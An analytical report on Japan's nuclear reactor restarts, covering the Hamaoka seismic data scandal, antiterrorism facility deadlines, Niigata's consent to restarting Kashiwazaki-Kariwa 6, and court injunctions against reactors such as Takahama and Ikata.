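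Estimates of ground motion depend on assumptions about how a fault breaks, so engineers run many simulations. Chubu Electric told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as representative. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that its staff had in fact first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Selecting waves this way would make the set misleading even if each wave was genuinely calculated.

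A committee of outside lawyers appointed by the company examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper conduct, such as false explanations or concealment, in at least 208. Records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. The committee concluded that the practice had begun by about 2012, but it may have begun before the Fukushima accident and the stricter rules. *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), a Kyodo story reposted by nuclear-news, cites an unnamed source who traced the practice to efforts to restart Hamaoka 5 after an earthquake in 2009.

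According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), whistleblowers inside Chubu Electric raised concerns about the problem in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. The NRA suspended its review in December 2025, after a whistleblower's tip led to months of investigation. Chubu Electric publicly acknowledged the problem on 5 January 2026.

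The committee's report came out in September. Chubu Electric withdrew both applications, and its president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, resigned. The committee had not linked either man directly to the manipulation. But it found that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team seeking the permit because the review was taking so long, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2* (2026). That pressure may have pushed staff towards misconduct.

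The company disciplined seven former executives in November, including Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred, and submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). On 1 December, 张 (2026) relayed Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat had rated the violation at the worst of four levels (*日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*). Unnamed sources expected a penalty before the end of the year. Hayashi had said the company would apply again after reforming itself.

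The Hamaoka case weakens any argument that a long review is a thorough one. The NRA holds its review meetings in public and webcasts them, yet nine years of questions did not reveal how the company had chosen its waves. The reviewers at Tsuruga 2 could compare a later document with an earlier one, but at Hamaoka they saw only the results the company had selected. More meetings would probably not have helped much. The NRA would have had a better chance of discovering the problem by running independent calculations or requiring utilities to hand over every simulation they had run.

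### The deadline for antiterrorism facilities

The 2013 rules include one requirement that a utility can meet after restarting. Each reactor needs a backup facility that can prevent the containment from failing if terrorists crash an aircraft into the plant or otherwise destroy much of it. The facility can lower the pressure in the reactor, pump in water from its own supply and vent the containment through filters. Utilities had five years to finish it after the NRA approved the construction plan for the main plant.

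Several utilities fell behind schedule. In April 2019 the NRA decided not to extend the deadlines, so any reactor without a finished facility by its deadline would have to shut down. Sendai 1 was the first to shut down, because it had been the first through the review and had the earliest deadline. The NRA had approved its construction plan in March 2015, which made the deadline March 2020, and Kyushu Electric stopped the reactor that month. The facility became available on 11 November 2020, and the reactor restarted soon afterwards.

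Later cases exposed a flaw in how the NRA counted the five years. The count included time when a reactor was idle, although an aircraft attack is a much greater danger to a running reactor. Kansai Electric restarted Mihama 3 in June 2021 and had to stop it again in October because its five years had run out. Onagawa 2 returned to service at the end of 2024 and faced a shutdown in December 2026, according to RYT9, a Thai news site.

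In August 2026 the NRA decided to start the deadline period later, at its final check of the main plant before commercial use. It had received 152 public comments on the proposal, and the new rule took effect on 11 September. Onagawa 2 can now keep running without the facility until about the end of 2029. The new rule fits the risk better than the old one because it limits how long a reactor runs without the facility. But it also allows more running time without it, and it benefited utilities that were late with construction.

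The new rule excludes reactors whose deadline had already passed, namely Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026) reports that the NRA justified this partly by noting that construction was under way and the owners had published completion dates. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 had missed its deadline on 13 October 2025, and TEPCO was aiming to finish the facility in August 2029. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO announced that it would have to revise this schedule because some of the concrete in a main structure had an uneven finish. It gave no new date, although Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) put the delay at more than a year.

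If that estimate is right, unit 7 must therefore stay shut into the next decade, while unit 6 runs without a finished facility. Both reactors received their first permit on the same day. TEPCO maintains that the missing facility does not directly hinder its response to a severe accident, since the plant has other emergency equipment. If so, the different treatment of the two units depends more on the history of the deadline than on a difference in danger. Unit 6 could face the same problem later, because its new deadline is April 2031 and TEPCO's provisional completion date, set before the concrete problem became known, was September 2031.

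### Are the reviews too slow?

Critics can point out that restarts have fallen far short of expectations. In July 2016 the Institute of Energy Economics, Japan, estimated that 19 reactors could be back by March 2018, but only five had returned to commercial operation by then. The institute also calculated that in a region that uses about 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, stopping one large reactor of 1 gigawatt for a year adds 60 billion yen to fuel costs and 4 million tonnes to carbon dioxide emissions. The upgrades have cost another $700 million to $1 billion per reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association.

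A long review can also harm safety, because a utility whose managers are angry about a review in its tenth year has more reason to cut corners than one that expects an answer in two years. Hamaoka only partly supports this argument, since the manipulation began before Chubu Electric had applied. Delay also doesn't excuse the manipulation, since Hokkaido Electric waited longer for Tomari 3 and eventually got its permit.

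Defenders of the review's pace point first to the NRA's independence from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy markets in 2022, Japan's prime minister announced that nine reactors would restart by that winter and seven more by the following summer. The restarts missed that timetable, but a regulator that could meet such a target on demand would be hard to call independent. Some questions also take years of fieldwork to answer, and the dispute at Tomari 3 ended in the utility's favour because the utility had time to gather more evidence.

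But the NRA could remain independent while setting a deadline for a utility to prove its case, and could refuse the permit if the utility fails, without lowering the standard. With a deadline, Japan Atomic Power would probably have lost the Tsuruga 2 case years earlier, and could have used the time for new surveys or for closing the plant. The drawback is that Hokkaido Electric might have lost too. The NRA has tried a milder approach, giving utilities a list of unresolved issues after each meeting so that they can prepare for the next. Faster reviews would do little to speed up restarts at reactors such as Tokai 2, where the utility is still building what the NRA approved.

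The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sent a team of foreign regulators to Japan to review the NRA from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the team's report followed on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Kaifu (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, told the IAEA's board that the mission had found a highly independent regulator and a stronger regulatory framework. This is the Japanese government's summary of a review of its own system, but the finding of independence is consistent with the NRA's refusal of Tsuruga 2. Such missions compare a regulator's powers, staffing and procedures with international standards but do not recalculate the ground motion at individual plants, so a good result is weak evidence that the NRA would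 detect another case like Hamaoka.

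## Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the consent of the prefecture

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata Prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear power plant, with seven reactors and a capacity of about 8.2 gigawatts. It belongs to TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA gave units 6 and 7 their first permit in December 2017, but TEPCO did not restart unit 6 until January 2026, and unit 7 is still shut. The last obstacle to restarting unit 6 was getting the agreement of Niigata's governor, which no law required.

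### Consent without a statute

In Japan only the national government regulates nuclear safety. According to ATOMICA (2011), an online encyclopedia of nuclear energy, local governments have no legal power to make safety demands of a plant, although disaster law requires them to respond to an accident. They therefore negotiate safety agreements with utilities. Fukushima Prefecture and TEPCO signed the first in 1969. A typical agreement requires the utility to report problems quickly, admit local inspectors and get local approval before building or altering a facility.

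The agreements differ on restarts. Unit 6 had been shut down for a routine inspection, and Niigata's agreement has no clause requiring local approval to restart a reactor after one. After the Fukushima accident, a study group of Niigata municipalities asked the national regulator, the prefecture and TEPCO what such approval rested on. The answer was that it rested on "social judgement" rather than on law or the agreement. Under a 2005 amendment, Niigata can demand that TEPCO shut a reactor down, and TEPCO must then consult the prefecture before restarting it.

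Niigata had firmer control over the filtered vents that the NRA requires at units 6 and 7. In 2017 TEPCO confirmed in writing that it could not put them into service without the prefecture's approval under the agreement. But when explaining the document, TEPCO added that its staff would vent the reactor in an emergency whatever the circumstances.

National policy also gives governors influence. After the NRA issues a permit, the industry ministry formally asks the governor to "understand" the government's wish to restart the reactor. At Sendai, the minister sent that request on 12 September 2014 and the governor agreed on 7 November, according to an NRA table of local decisions. In August 2025 the chief cabinet secretary told ministers that restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa depended on deeper local understanding, according to the minutes of their meeting.

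A utility that restarted a reactor over a governor's objection would therefore break no statute, but it would defy government policy. It would also antagonise an official whose approval it needs for its next alteration and whose staff would organise an evacuation. TEPCO was deferring to the governor well before the Fukushima accident. After an earthquake shut Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, TEPCO began unit 7's test run about three months after the national regulator found the unit safe, largely because it was waiting for the governor's consent.

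### The fuel ban and Niigata's inquiries

Two security failures at the plant became known in 2021. An employee had entered the central control room with someone else's identity card, and intruder-detection equipment had been broken for long periods at several places. The NRA rated the second failure "red", the worst of its four levels. That April it forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the plant. A reactor cannot run without fuel in its core, so the order amounted to an operating ban.

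The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, after 4,268 person-hours of additional inspections, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026). The regulator judged that TEPCO could now be expected to improve on its own initiative, and reaffirmed that it had no reason to consider the company technically unfit to run a reactor. Like the NRC's test of character at Three Mile Island, this assessment went beyond checking repairs, because the NRA had to predict how TEPCO would behave once inspectors paid it less attention.

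Niigata meanwhile conducted its own inquiries. Three of them covered the causes of the Fukushima accident, its effects on health and daily life, and safe evacuation, and the prefecture finished summarizing all three in September 2023. A technical committee then examined 22 aspects of the plant's safety. In February 2025 it reported no particular problem with 18. On the other four, including TEPCO's fitness to operate the plant, it said only that its findings did not contradict the NRA's judgement.

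The prefecture also simulated the radiation doses from an accident. In parts of the zone closest to the plant, doses could reach the level at which international standards call for protective action. In its summary of the evidence, Niigata expected residents to avoid these doses by leaving early, as the evacuation plan provides, but that depends on their being able to leave in time. The NRA's review covers the plant but not the evacuation plans around it, so the prefecture was examining something the regulator had not.

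The ban and the inquiries explain less of unit 6's delay than the dates suggest. TEPCO's timeline, *6号機 これまでの工程*, shows that the NRA approved the reactor's construction plan only in September 2024 and its operating rules in February 2025. TEPCO loaded 872 fuel assemblies that June and finished its technical preparations on 28 October. Unit 6 could not have run during the fuel ban even if TEPCO's security had been perfect, and the governor gave final consent less than two months after the reactor was ready.

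Unit 7 lost more because it already had an approved construction plan when the ban began. The ban used up 32 months of its five-year grace period for the antiterrorism facility, and the grace period ended five weeks before the governor announced his decision.

### The governor's decision

On 21 March 2024, the industry ministry asked Governor Hideyo Hanazumi for his understanding. Over the next 20 months the prefecture held public hearings, consulted mayors and commissioned an opinion survey. The main questionnaire went to 12,000 adults across Niigata, and a separate online survey covered people living within 30 kilometres of the plant. In the main survey, 58 percent agreed that evacuation roads needed further work and another 32 percent somewhat agreed.

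*原発再稼働過程における知事同意の位相* (Izumi, 2024), a study of governors' consent to restarts, treated Niigata as a case of governors avoiding the decision. Governor Hanazumi announced his decision on 21 November 2025, saying he would accept the restart after confirming how the national government would respond to seven matters. JAIF reports that he cited the NRA's approval, the stability of nuclear supply and eastern Japan's need for electricity. He also said that "we cannot halt the restart based merely on vague anxieties".

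Hanazumi asked the prefectural assembly whether it had confidence in him as governor, so the decision about two reactors became a vote on his governorship. On 22 December the assembly backed him in a resolution attached to a budget bill. Bloomberg's *Japan's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval* (2025) described the vote as lawmakers' formal approval of the plant. A member who opposed the restart but did not want the governor to resign, or who wanted the rest of the budget, could not vote against the restart alone.

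On the same day, Hanazumi wrote to the industry minister and the head of the NRA's secretariat about the seven matters. Both replied on 23 December, and Hanazumi gave his consent that day. The replies came quickly, but the government had known since November what he would ask and had time to consider it. The minister gave few dates. The most specific promise was to equip about 50 shelters over five years, and the only timing given for road improvements was "as soon as possible".

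TEPCO applied on 24 December to begin operation and started unit 6 in January. An alarm led to a shutdown within days. The reactor resumed sending power to the grid on 16 February, and another alarm, concerning a control rod, followed the next day. On 20 February, during a planned pause in the start-up, prefectural and municipal officials and four experts inspected the plant under the safety agreement. Their published comments were favourable, and the chair of Niigata's technical committee confirmed that the reactor was safe. Commercial operation began on 16 April, and Niigata ended its extra start-up monitoring.

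### Seven matters after the restart

Niigata had asked for a progress report at least once a year. The first arrived on 20 November 2026, seven months after unit 6 began commercial operation. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) compared the report with the promises of December 2025 and with the prefecture's records.

| What Niigata asked the government to do | State in November 2026 |
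|---|---|
| Explain the need for nuclear power and its safety to residents | Newspaper, station and bus-stop advertisements; online videos due in December |
| Keep improving safety and recheck it when new knowledge appears | New assessment of faults off the coast did not change the assumptions for units 6 and 7 |
| Prepare residents for an emergency and link private firms with the military, police and fire services | Guidance on sheltering published in October; talks between firms and emergency services due to start by the end of the year |
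| Improve evacuation roads, snow clearing and shelters | Shelter projects begun at 24 of about 50 sites; road works finished at 0 of 88 sites |
| Take responsibility for armed attack, spent fuel and compensation | No-fly zone for drones widened from about 300 to 1,000 metres; national reprocessing plant for spent fuel still unfinished |
| Make the government's team for monitoring TEPCO effective | Two meetings, the second lasting 20 minutes |
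| Reform grants that reach only part of the 30-kilometre emergency zone | About 12 billion yen for Niigata this fiscal year; no answer on covering the whole zone |

Even at the shelters, this year's work is only design at 22 of the 24. The shelters are schools that need more airtight walls and windows and air conditioning that does not draw in outside air. Of the 88 road sites, 81 were still at the survey or design stage in September and seven were under construction. The prefecture has already made the bridges on these routes safe from collapse, and the remaining bridge work would let them reopen quickly after a major earthquake. Niigata's regional plan aims to finish 23 percent of the road works by March 2028 and 82 percent by March 2030.

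These works matter most in the kind of accident that residents fear. About 18,000 people live within roughly 5 kilometres of the plant and would leave before any release of radioactive material. Another 398,000 live between 5 and 30 kilometres away and would first stay indoors. Staying in an ordinary wooden house is about half as dangerous as staying outside. If an earthquake had destroyed their homes, they would need a shelter or a passable road. TEPCO restarted the reactor in January, and the whole zone gets heavy snow in winter.

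A condition that the operator or the government can meet after restart is worth less than one it must meet beforehand, because whoever imposed it can no longer withhold approval, the strongest means of enforcing it. The NRC faced the same problem at Three Mile Island, and Niigata's position is weaker. It can demand a shutdown under its agreement with TEPCO, but most of the seven promises came from the national government, which is not a party to that agreement. Shutting the reactor would punish TEPCO for delays in building roads, some of which the prefecture itself builds.

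Strictly speaking, the government met Niigata's condition before the restart, because Hanazumi's letter asked it to confirm how it would respond and did not require the road works to be finished. The governor obtained a public commitment, annual reporting and money. The government has since provided grants for the works, and it might have spent less on them if no restart had been at stake. Waiting until the works were finished would have kept unit 6 shut into the 2030s.

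Some of the matters could never have been preconditions, because nobody can show that a team supervises a running plant well until the plant runs, and permanent disposal of nuclear waste will take decades. Spent fuel is nevertheless a growing problem. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Unit 6's cooling pool was 88 percent full in June 2026. Roads and shelters, however, could have been built before start-up, or at least the most urgent ones. Niigata could have named those sites and made their completion a condition of start-up, leaving the rest for later.

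TEPCO's behaviour since the decision is also evidence of what the consent achieved. Four new security cases have come to light since November 2025. In one, an operator used his own identity card to let out a colleague who had left his behind. The gate should have stopped them, but it had often failed in this way since about 2016, including during the fuel ban and the NRA's inspections. TEPCO had made no firm plan to replace the system. The NRA gave this case its mildest rating, but it put the plant under additional inspection over a more serious one, in which an employee had copied secret documents and taken them home.

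On 19 November 2026 Hanazumi wrote to TEPCO's president asking the company to look for organisational causes, and he asked the NRA to respond strictly. The day before, NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka had said he saw no common cause behind the minor cases. If the governor had still been deciding whether to consent, TEPCO would have had a stronger reason to satisfy him, whatever the NRA thought.

### More municipalities at Tokai 2

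Most of the towns that would have to evacuate in an accident had no separate right of consent in Niigata's process. The arrangement is broader at Tokai 2, a plant northeast of Tokyo. On 29 March 2018 its owner, Japan Atomic Power, signed an agreement with Ibaraki Prefecture, the host village of Tokai and five nearby cities, including Mito, the prefectural capital. The agreement was the first in Japan to state that a restart needs prior approval from municipalities within 30 kilometres, as well as from the host and the prefecture.

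The agreement's legal force is disputed. According to a 2018 opinion by lawyers for a local government workers' union, a vice-president of the company said that the municipalities had no veto and then retracted the remark. The lawyers argued about the agreement's effect because some people regard such documents as gentlemen's agreements. Tokai 2 has not restarted, so nobody has yet had to settle what happens if six of the seven local governments agree and one refuses. A court has separately barred the reactor from running because of inadequate evacuation plans.

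Including the neighbours gives those at risk more say in the decision, but it also lets one city block a restart that all the others accept, or demand concessions for its vote. Requiring a large majority could reduce that danger, though residents of an outvoted city would then have to accept a risk their council had rejected.

### Legitimacy and the missing rules

The case for local consent starts with who bears the risk. When all seven reactors were available, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa supplied about a fifth of the electricity used in the Tokyo region. An accident would harm Niigata first, and local governments there must also plan and run the evacuation. The NRA can judge whether a pump will survive an earthquake, but it has no special authority to decide how much remaining risk people in Niigata should accept for the benefit of Tokyo. An elected governor has a better claim to make that decision,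 and voters can remove a governor who makes it badly.

This argument supports requiring consent from the people exposed to the danger, which Japan does not quite do. Some municipalities in Kyoto Prefecture must prepare evacuation plans for the Takahama plant in neighbouring Fukui. In a 2020 request to the national government, Kyoto complained that it and those municipalities had no part in consenting to restarts. The Asahi Shimbun's *Municipalities near nuclear plants want say over restarts* (2017) noted that host communities receive grants and tax revenue from a plant. In Niigata, TEPCO also promised new investment to support local industry. A host may accept the danger partly because it is paid to, while its neighbours face much the same danger without payment or a vote.

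Critics can object that the governor's veto has no criteria, deadline or appeal. No law specifies what a governor must consider, so a governor could refuse because of a weak evacuation plan, dislike of TEPCO or an approaching election. A governor can also avoid the political damage of refusing by commissioning another study. World Nuclear News put TEPCO's gain from running units 6 and 7 at about 100 billion yen a year, so an unexplained delay is expensive. Because consent is not a formal legal decision, a utility has no obvious ruling to challenge in court.

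The Niigata case supports part of this criticism. Sendai's governor took eight weeks to answer the government and Niigata's took 21 months, and no rule set a minimum or maximum time. But TEPCO was still preparing unit 6 for most of those 21 months, so the lack of a deadline delayed that reactor little. The lack of criteria probably mattered more, because Niigata never specified which roads or shelters had to be ready before it would agree.

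A bill drafted by the political party Ishin would legally require utilities to get the agreement of every prefecture the government designates. After hearing from municipalities, governors would have to weigh the likelihood of an accident, its effects on residents and the state of their disaster plans. Written criteria would make refusals easier to predict and contest, but the national government would find a statutory veto harder to override than the present custom. A deadline would need a rule for governors who don't respond. If silence counted as consent, a governor could let a restart happen without taking responsibility for it, and if it counted as refusal, the deadline would do little to end the delay.

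## Japanese courts and restarted reactors

A Japanese court can stop a reactor even after the NRA has approved it and the governor has consented. Between 2015 and 2020, judges issued four provisional orders against reactors that had the NRA's main permit, and other judges later cancelled all four. Three other rulings, two on Ohi and one on Tokai 2, did not stop any reactors because they would take effect only after all appeals had ended.

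### Two kinds of lawsuit

Residents can sue the utility in a civil court. They argue that an accident would violate their personality rights, which protect life and health in Japanese law, and ask the court to bar the utility from running the reactor. A full trial takes years. The Tokai 2 case, for example, began in 2012 and reached judgment in 2021. Residents therefore often ask for a provisional injunction, which takes effect at once and requires a shorter examination of the evidence.

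The other route is an administrative suit against the government to cancel the NRA's permit. According to a Justice Ministry summary, the Nagoya District Court accepted in March 2025 that people living within 170 kilometres of Takahama 1 and 2 could sue, although the plaintiffs lost. The court set that distance by estimating how far away an accident could expose people to 20 millisieverts of radiation a year and force them to evacuate.

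The test for these suits comes from the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992), on an older permit for the Ikata plant in western Japan. A judge reviews the government's safety assessment and should find the permit illegal if the agency relied on criteria unreasonable in light of current science, or on a review with errors or omissions too serious to overlook. In principle the residents must prove such a flaw. But the agency holds all the review documents, so it must first show that its criteria and procedure were reasonable. If it fails, the judge presumes they were unreasonable.

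Civil courts have adapted this test to cases in which the utility is the defendant. The Hiroshima High Court said in 2018 that a utility can either show that the NRA's criteria, and the NRA's finding that the reactor meets them, are reasonable, or show directly that the reactor poses no concrete danger. Residents objected that the first defence leaves no room for dangers that the criteria omit. The court replied that this was unavoidable because judging a reactor requires expertise in so many sciences.

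Judges disagree about how much the utility must prove, and whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose when the science is uncertain. Residents near Takahama argued that the 1992 judgment shifts the burden to the defendant. Jiji Press' *伊方原発、運転差し止め却下 運転停止中の3号機* (2021) reported that the Hiroshima District Court took the opposite view in a later Ikata case. The court required residents to show a concrete danger of shaking stronger than the 650 gal for which the plant was designed. They could not rely on stronger shaking recorded elsewhere without adjusting for the ground at Ikata.

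### Takahama and the judge's task

The question of proof reflects a disagreement about what the judge is there to decide. Under deferential review, the judge asks whether the regulator's criteria and reasoning were sound, while under fresh review the judge decides independently whether the plant is safe. The clearest example of fresh review is the Fukui District Court's May 2014 judgment against Ohi 3 and 4, which held that the danger to residents' lives was a matter for the court whatever the nuclear regulations required. The judgment never took effect, and Kansai Electric had already restarted both reactors when the Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court reversed it in July 2018.

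The Fukui court's next order did take effect. On 14 April 2015 the court issued a provisional injunction against Takahama 3 and 4, two months after they received their NRA permit, and called the NRA's standards "too gentle". JAIF reported that the NRA's chairman said the ruling contained factual mistakes, for example about the earthquake class of water supply equipment. On 24 December the same court lifted the injunction and refused to issue one for Ohi, according to Reuters' *Japan court clears way to restarting Kansai Electric nuclear plants* (2015).

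Kansai Electric restarted unit 3 on 29 January 2016 and unit 4 on 26 February, though a generator fault shut unit 4 down three days later. On 9 March, the Otsu District Court in neighbouring Shiga prefecture ordered the company to keep both reactors off. Twenty-nine residents had brought the case, and part of Shiga lies within 30 kilometres of the plant. Judge Yoshihiko Yamamoto held that, despite the NRA's approval, nobody could guarantee the reactors' safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Injunction remains on operation of Takahama reactors*. The parties had argued over whether the NRA's new standards were valid and whether 700 gal was a high enough estimate of the strongest shaking.

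Kansai Electric objected, and Yamamoto also heard the objection, JAIF noted. He upheld his order in July 2016, and the company removed the fuel from both reactors. The company called the decision "lacking rationality" in its appeal, Power Magazine reported. On 28 March 2017 the Osaka High Court lifted the injunction because it did not find the safety standards unreasonable. The residents chose not to appeal further, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactor restarts after lifting of injunction*. Kansai Electric restarted unit 4 on 17 May and unit 3 in June.

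In a fresh review, judges can make the kind of technical mistake that the NRA's chairman alleged. Deferential review, however, cannot correct an error that the regulator failed to notice. At Hamaoka the NRA accepted an earthquake estimate built on selected data, and a judge who asked only whether the NRA had reasoned well from its file would probably have accepted it too. A fresh review would have found the problem only if someone had given the judge the data that the company left out.

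### The volcano near Ikata

Ikata 3 belongs to Shikoku Electric and stands about 130 kilometres from Mount Aso, a volcano on the island of Kyushu. Roughly 90,000 years ago Aso erupted so violently that flows of hot gas and rock travelled up to 160 kilometres. No engineering could protect a reactor from such a flow, so the NRA's volcano guide restricts where a plant may stand. The utility must first judge whether the volcano is unlikely enough to erupt during the reactor's life. If the utility can neither rule out an eruption nor estimate its size, it must assume the largest in the volcano's past. A site that the flows might reach is unsuitable.

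On 13 December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred Shikoku Electric from running Ikata 3, the first such order from a high court. The court found the NRA's work reasonable on earthquakes, tsunamis, severe accidents and terrorism, but not on volcanoes. The judges limited the order to 30 September 2018, partly because a provisional case restricts the evidence a court can examine and the full lawsuit was still under way, according to *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant Unit*, published by CNIC, which opposes nuclear power.

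Different judges of the same court cancelled the order on 25 September 2018, five days before it would have expired, but they agreed with much of it. They found that volcanologists cannot predict the timing and size of an eruption decades ahead, so the guide's assumption that they could was unreasonable. Shikoku Electric pointed out that it had found no deposits from the ancient flow near the plant, but 90,000 years of erosion could have removed them. The company's computer simulation was suited to a collapsing lava dome, not an eruption of this kind. The judges concluded that the NRA's finding was unreasonable and that, under the guide as written, the site was unsuitable.

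The court still allowed the reactor to run, reasoning that Japanese society tolerates the risk. An eruption on that scale happens about once in 10,000 years across all of Japan's volcanoes, and one at Aso could kill more than 10 million people. The government had no plans for such an eruption, no other law required anyone to prepare, and most citizens did not object. The court therefore held that a reactor need not be designed for such an eruption unless there were reasonable grounds to expect one while the reactor was in use.

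Residents replied that the NRA makes utilities consider far rarer events, such as fires from aircraft crashes with a probability of one in 10 million years. The judges answered that a catastrophic eruption differs because it could destroy the country. That is a serious reason to treat eruptions separately, since a reactor accident might add little to the destruction nearby. But the judges' evidence that the public accepted the risk was weak, because people who have never considered a risk have not agreed to bear it, and the lack of a government plan may only be due to neglect.

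The litigation did make the NRA state its assumption openly. In March 2018, three months after the injunction, the NRA confirmed a staff paper explaining that society accepts the risk of giant eruptions. The NRA maintained that it had always regulated on this basis, though the judges could not find the idea in the volcano guide.

In January 2020 the Hiroshima High Court again barred Ikata 3 from operating, until the first judgment in the full lawsuit. It held that the NRA had wrongly accepted that no active fault ran close to the site, and that Shikoku Electric had underestimated the ash from a large eruption of Aso. On 18 March 2021 the same court cancelled this order as well, and required residents to show a concrete danger. Later suits over Ikata 3 failed in Oita in 2024, in Hiroshima and Matsuyama in 2025, and in Iwakuni in February 2026, when the judge said a massive eruption was not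 imminent, according to Adnkronos' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor*.

In a February 2026 briefing, lawyers for Ikata residents accused some judges of believing in a new "safety myth" and following the government's policy. They complained that the 484-page judgment they were appealing gave about two pages to the Fukushima accident, and that the judges had copied the NRA's reasoning. The length of a passage is poor evidence of bias, but the second complaint, if true, is a fair criticism of deferential review.

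### Earthquake estimates at Ohi

The Ohi permit case depended on one sentence in the NRA's earthquake guidelines, in which the agency told reviewers to consider how earthquakes can vary from their estimated size. Engineers make this estimate from the area of the fault, using a formula fitted to past earthquakes. The formula gives an average, and real earthquakes on faults of the same size can be stronger or weaker.

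On 4 December 2020 the Osaka District Court cancelled the permit for Ohi 3 and 4 in a suit by 130 residents of Fukui and six neighbouring prefectures. It held that the NRA had not examined whether to add a margin to the average. The government argued that other cautious assumptions, such as a longer fault, already covered the uncertainty. World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units* explained that the reactors could keep running because the residents had not asked for a provisional injunction. The government appealed on 17 December, according to Argus Media's *Tokyo defends nuclear programme with court order appeal* (2020).

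The Osaka High Court restored the permit on 28 May 2026, finding the NRA's approval reasonable, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors*. The NRA had deleted the sentence that had caused the dispute in June 2022, while the appeal was pending, but the deletion could not settle how much margin an earthquake estimate needs.

The district judges applied the 1992 test rather than carrying out a fresh review, and found what they considered a serious omission in the NRA's reasoning. The first Ikata order also held the NRA to its own guide, while the 2018 decision went beyond the guide to let the reactor run. So a court can rule against a utility under deferential review, and can rule for one while departing from the regulator's reasoning.

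### The cost of the cancelled orders

The four provisional orders were in force for about 65 reactor-months, counting each reactor separately. The reactors lost less operating time than that, because some of them would have been shut anyway.

| Order | In force | Reactor-months in force | Estimated operation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 3 and 4, Fukui | 14 April to 24 December 2015 | 17 | little or none |
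| Takahama 3 and 4, Otsu | 9 March 2016 to 28 March 2017 | 25 | up to 25 |
| Ikata 3, Hiroshima | 13 December 2017 to 25 September 2018 | 9 | about 8 |
| Ikata 3, Hiroshima | 17 January 2020 to 18 March 2021 | 14 | about 11 |

By these estimates, the orders prevented at most about 44 reactor-months of operation. Kansai Electric restarted the first Takahama reactor only five weeks after the Fukui order ended, so that order probably made little difference. The Otsu figure does not account for the repairs that unit 4 needed, but it also omits the weeks the company spent preparing both reactors to restart after the court's decision. Ikata 3 was already shut for inspection when each order came. JAIF reported that it had been due to restart in January 2018. In January 2020, Shikoku Electric had already removed the fuel, and the estimate assumes that this inspection would have taken about as long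 as the previous one.

JAIF put the benefit of running Ikata 3 at 3.5 billion yen a month, so 19 lost months would have cost Shikoku Electric roughly 66 billion yen. That is a heavy loss for one company, but the courts have caused only a small part of Japan's overall delay. The wait for Tomari 3's permit alone was more than twice as long as all four court orders combined.

Utilities object to the unpredictability as much as to the cost. A company can spend years satisfying the NRA and then have to shut its reactor down immediately because of one judge's view of the risk from a volcano. The Hiroshima High Court twice ordered Ikata 3 to stop and twice allowed it to run again, all in less than three and a half years. The 2017 order did not require the residents to deposit money against the company's losses. *Who is qualified to determine nuclear plant safety*, from the American Nuclear Society,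 a professional body, presents the Takahama dispute as a contest over who has the final responsibility for judging safety.

A higher standard for provisional orders would reduce this uncertainty but weaken the only kind of ruling that has stopped a running reactor. Residents may live beside a reactor for a decade before a full trial and its appeals end with a finding that it is unsafe. Quicker decisions on utilities' objections, by judges who did not issue the original order, would address the complaint with less risk to residents.

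### Evacuation plans

Residents' lawyers reply that courts have examined a danger the NRA leaves out. International standards describe five independent layers of protection, from preventing faults to limiting the harm once radioactive material has escaped, and the fifth layer includes evacuation. The NRA's permit does not depend on evacuation plans, so an administrative suit is a poor way to challenge those plans, and residents have mostly used civil suits instead.

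On 18 March 2021, the same day that the Hiroshima High Court lifted the injunction against Ikata 3, the Mito District Court barred Japan Atomic Power from running Tokai 2. It found no serious error in the NRA's review of the plant itself, but ruled against the company because more than 900,000 people lived within 30 kilometres and only five of the 14 municipalities in that zone had evacuation plans. The court ruled for the 79 of 224 plaintiffs who lived inside the zone. The case went on appeal to the Tokyo High Court. The judgment has not kept the reactor from operating any sooner, because the delayed safety works at the plant are still unfinished.

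The earthquake on the Noto peninsula in January 2024 strengthened the residents' argument. Yoko Okawa, a lawyer who opposes the plants, pointed out that collapsed houses had made it impossible to shelter indoors and damaged roads had cut off escape. Under national guidelines, officials are supposed to identify the most contaminated areas within hours of a release and evacuate them, but they can't evacuate people if the roads are blocked.

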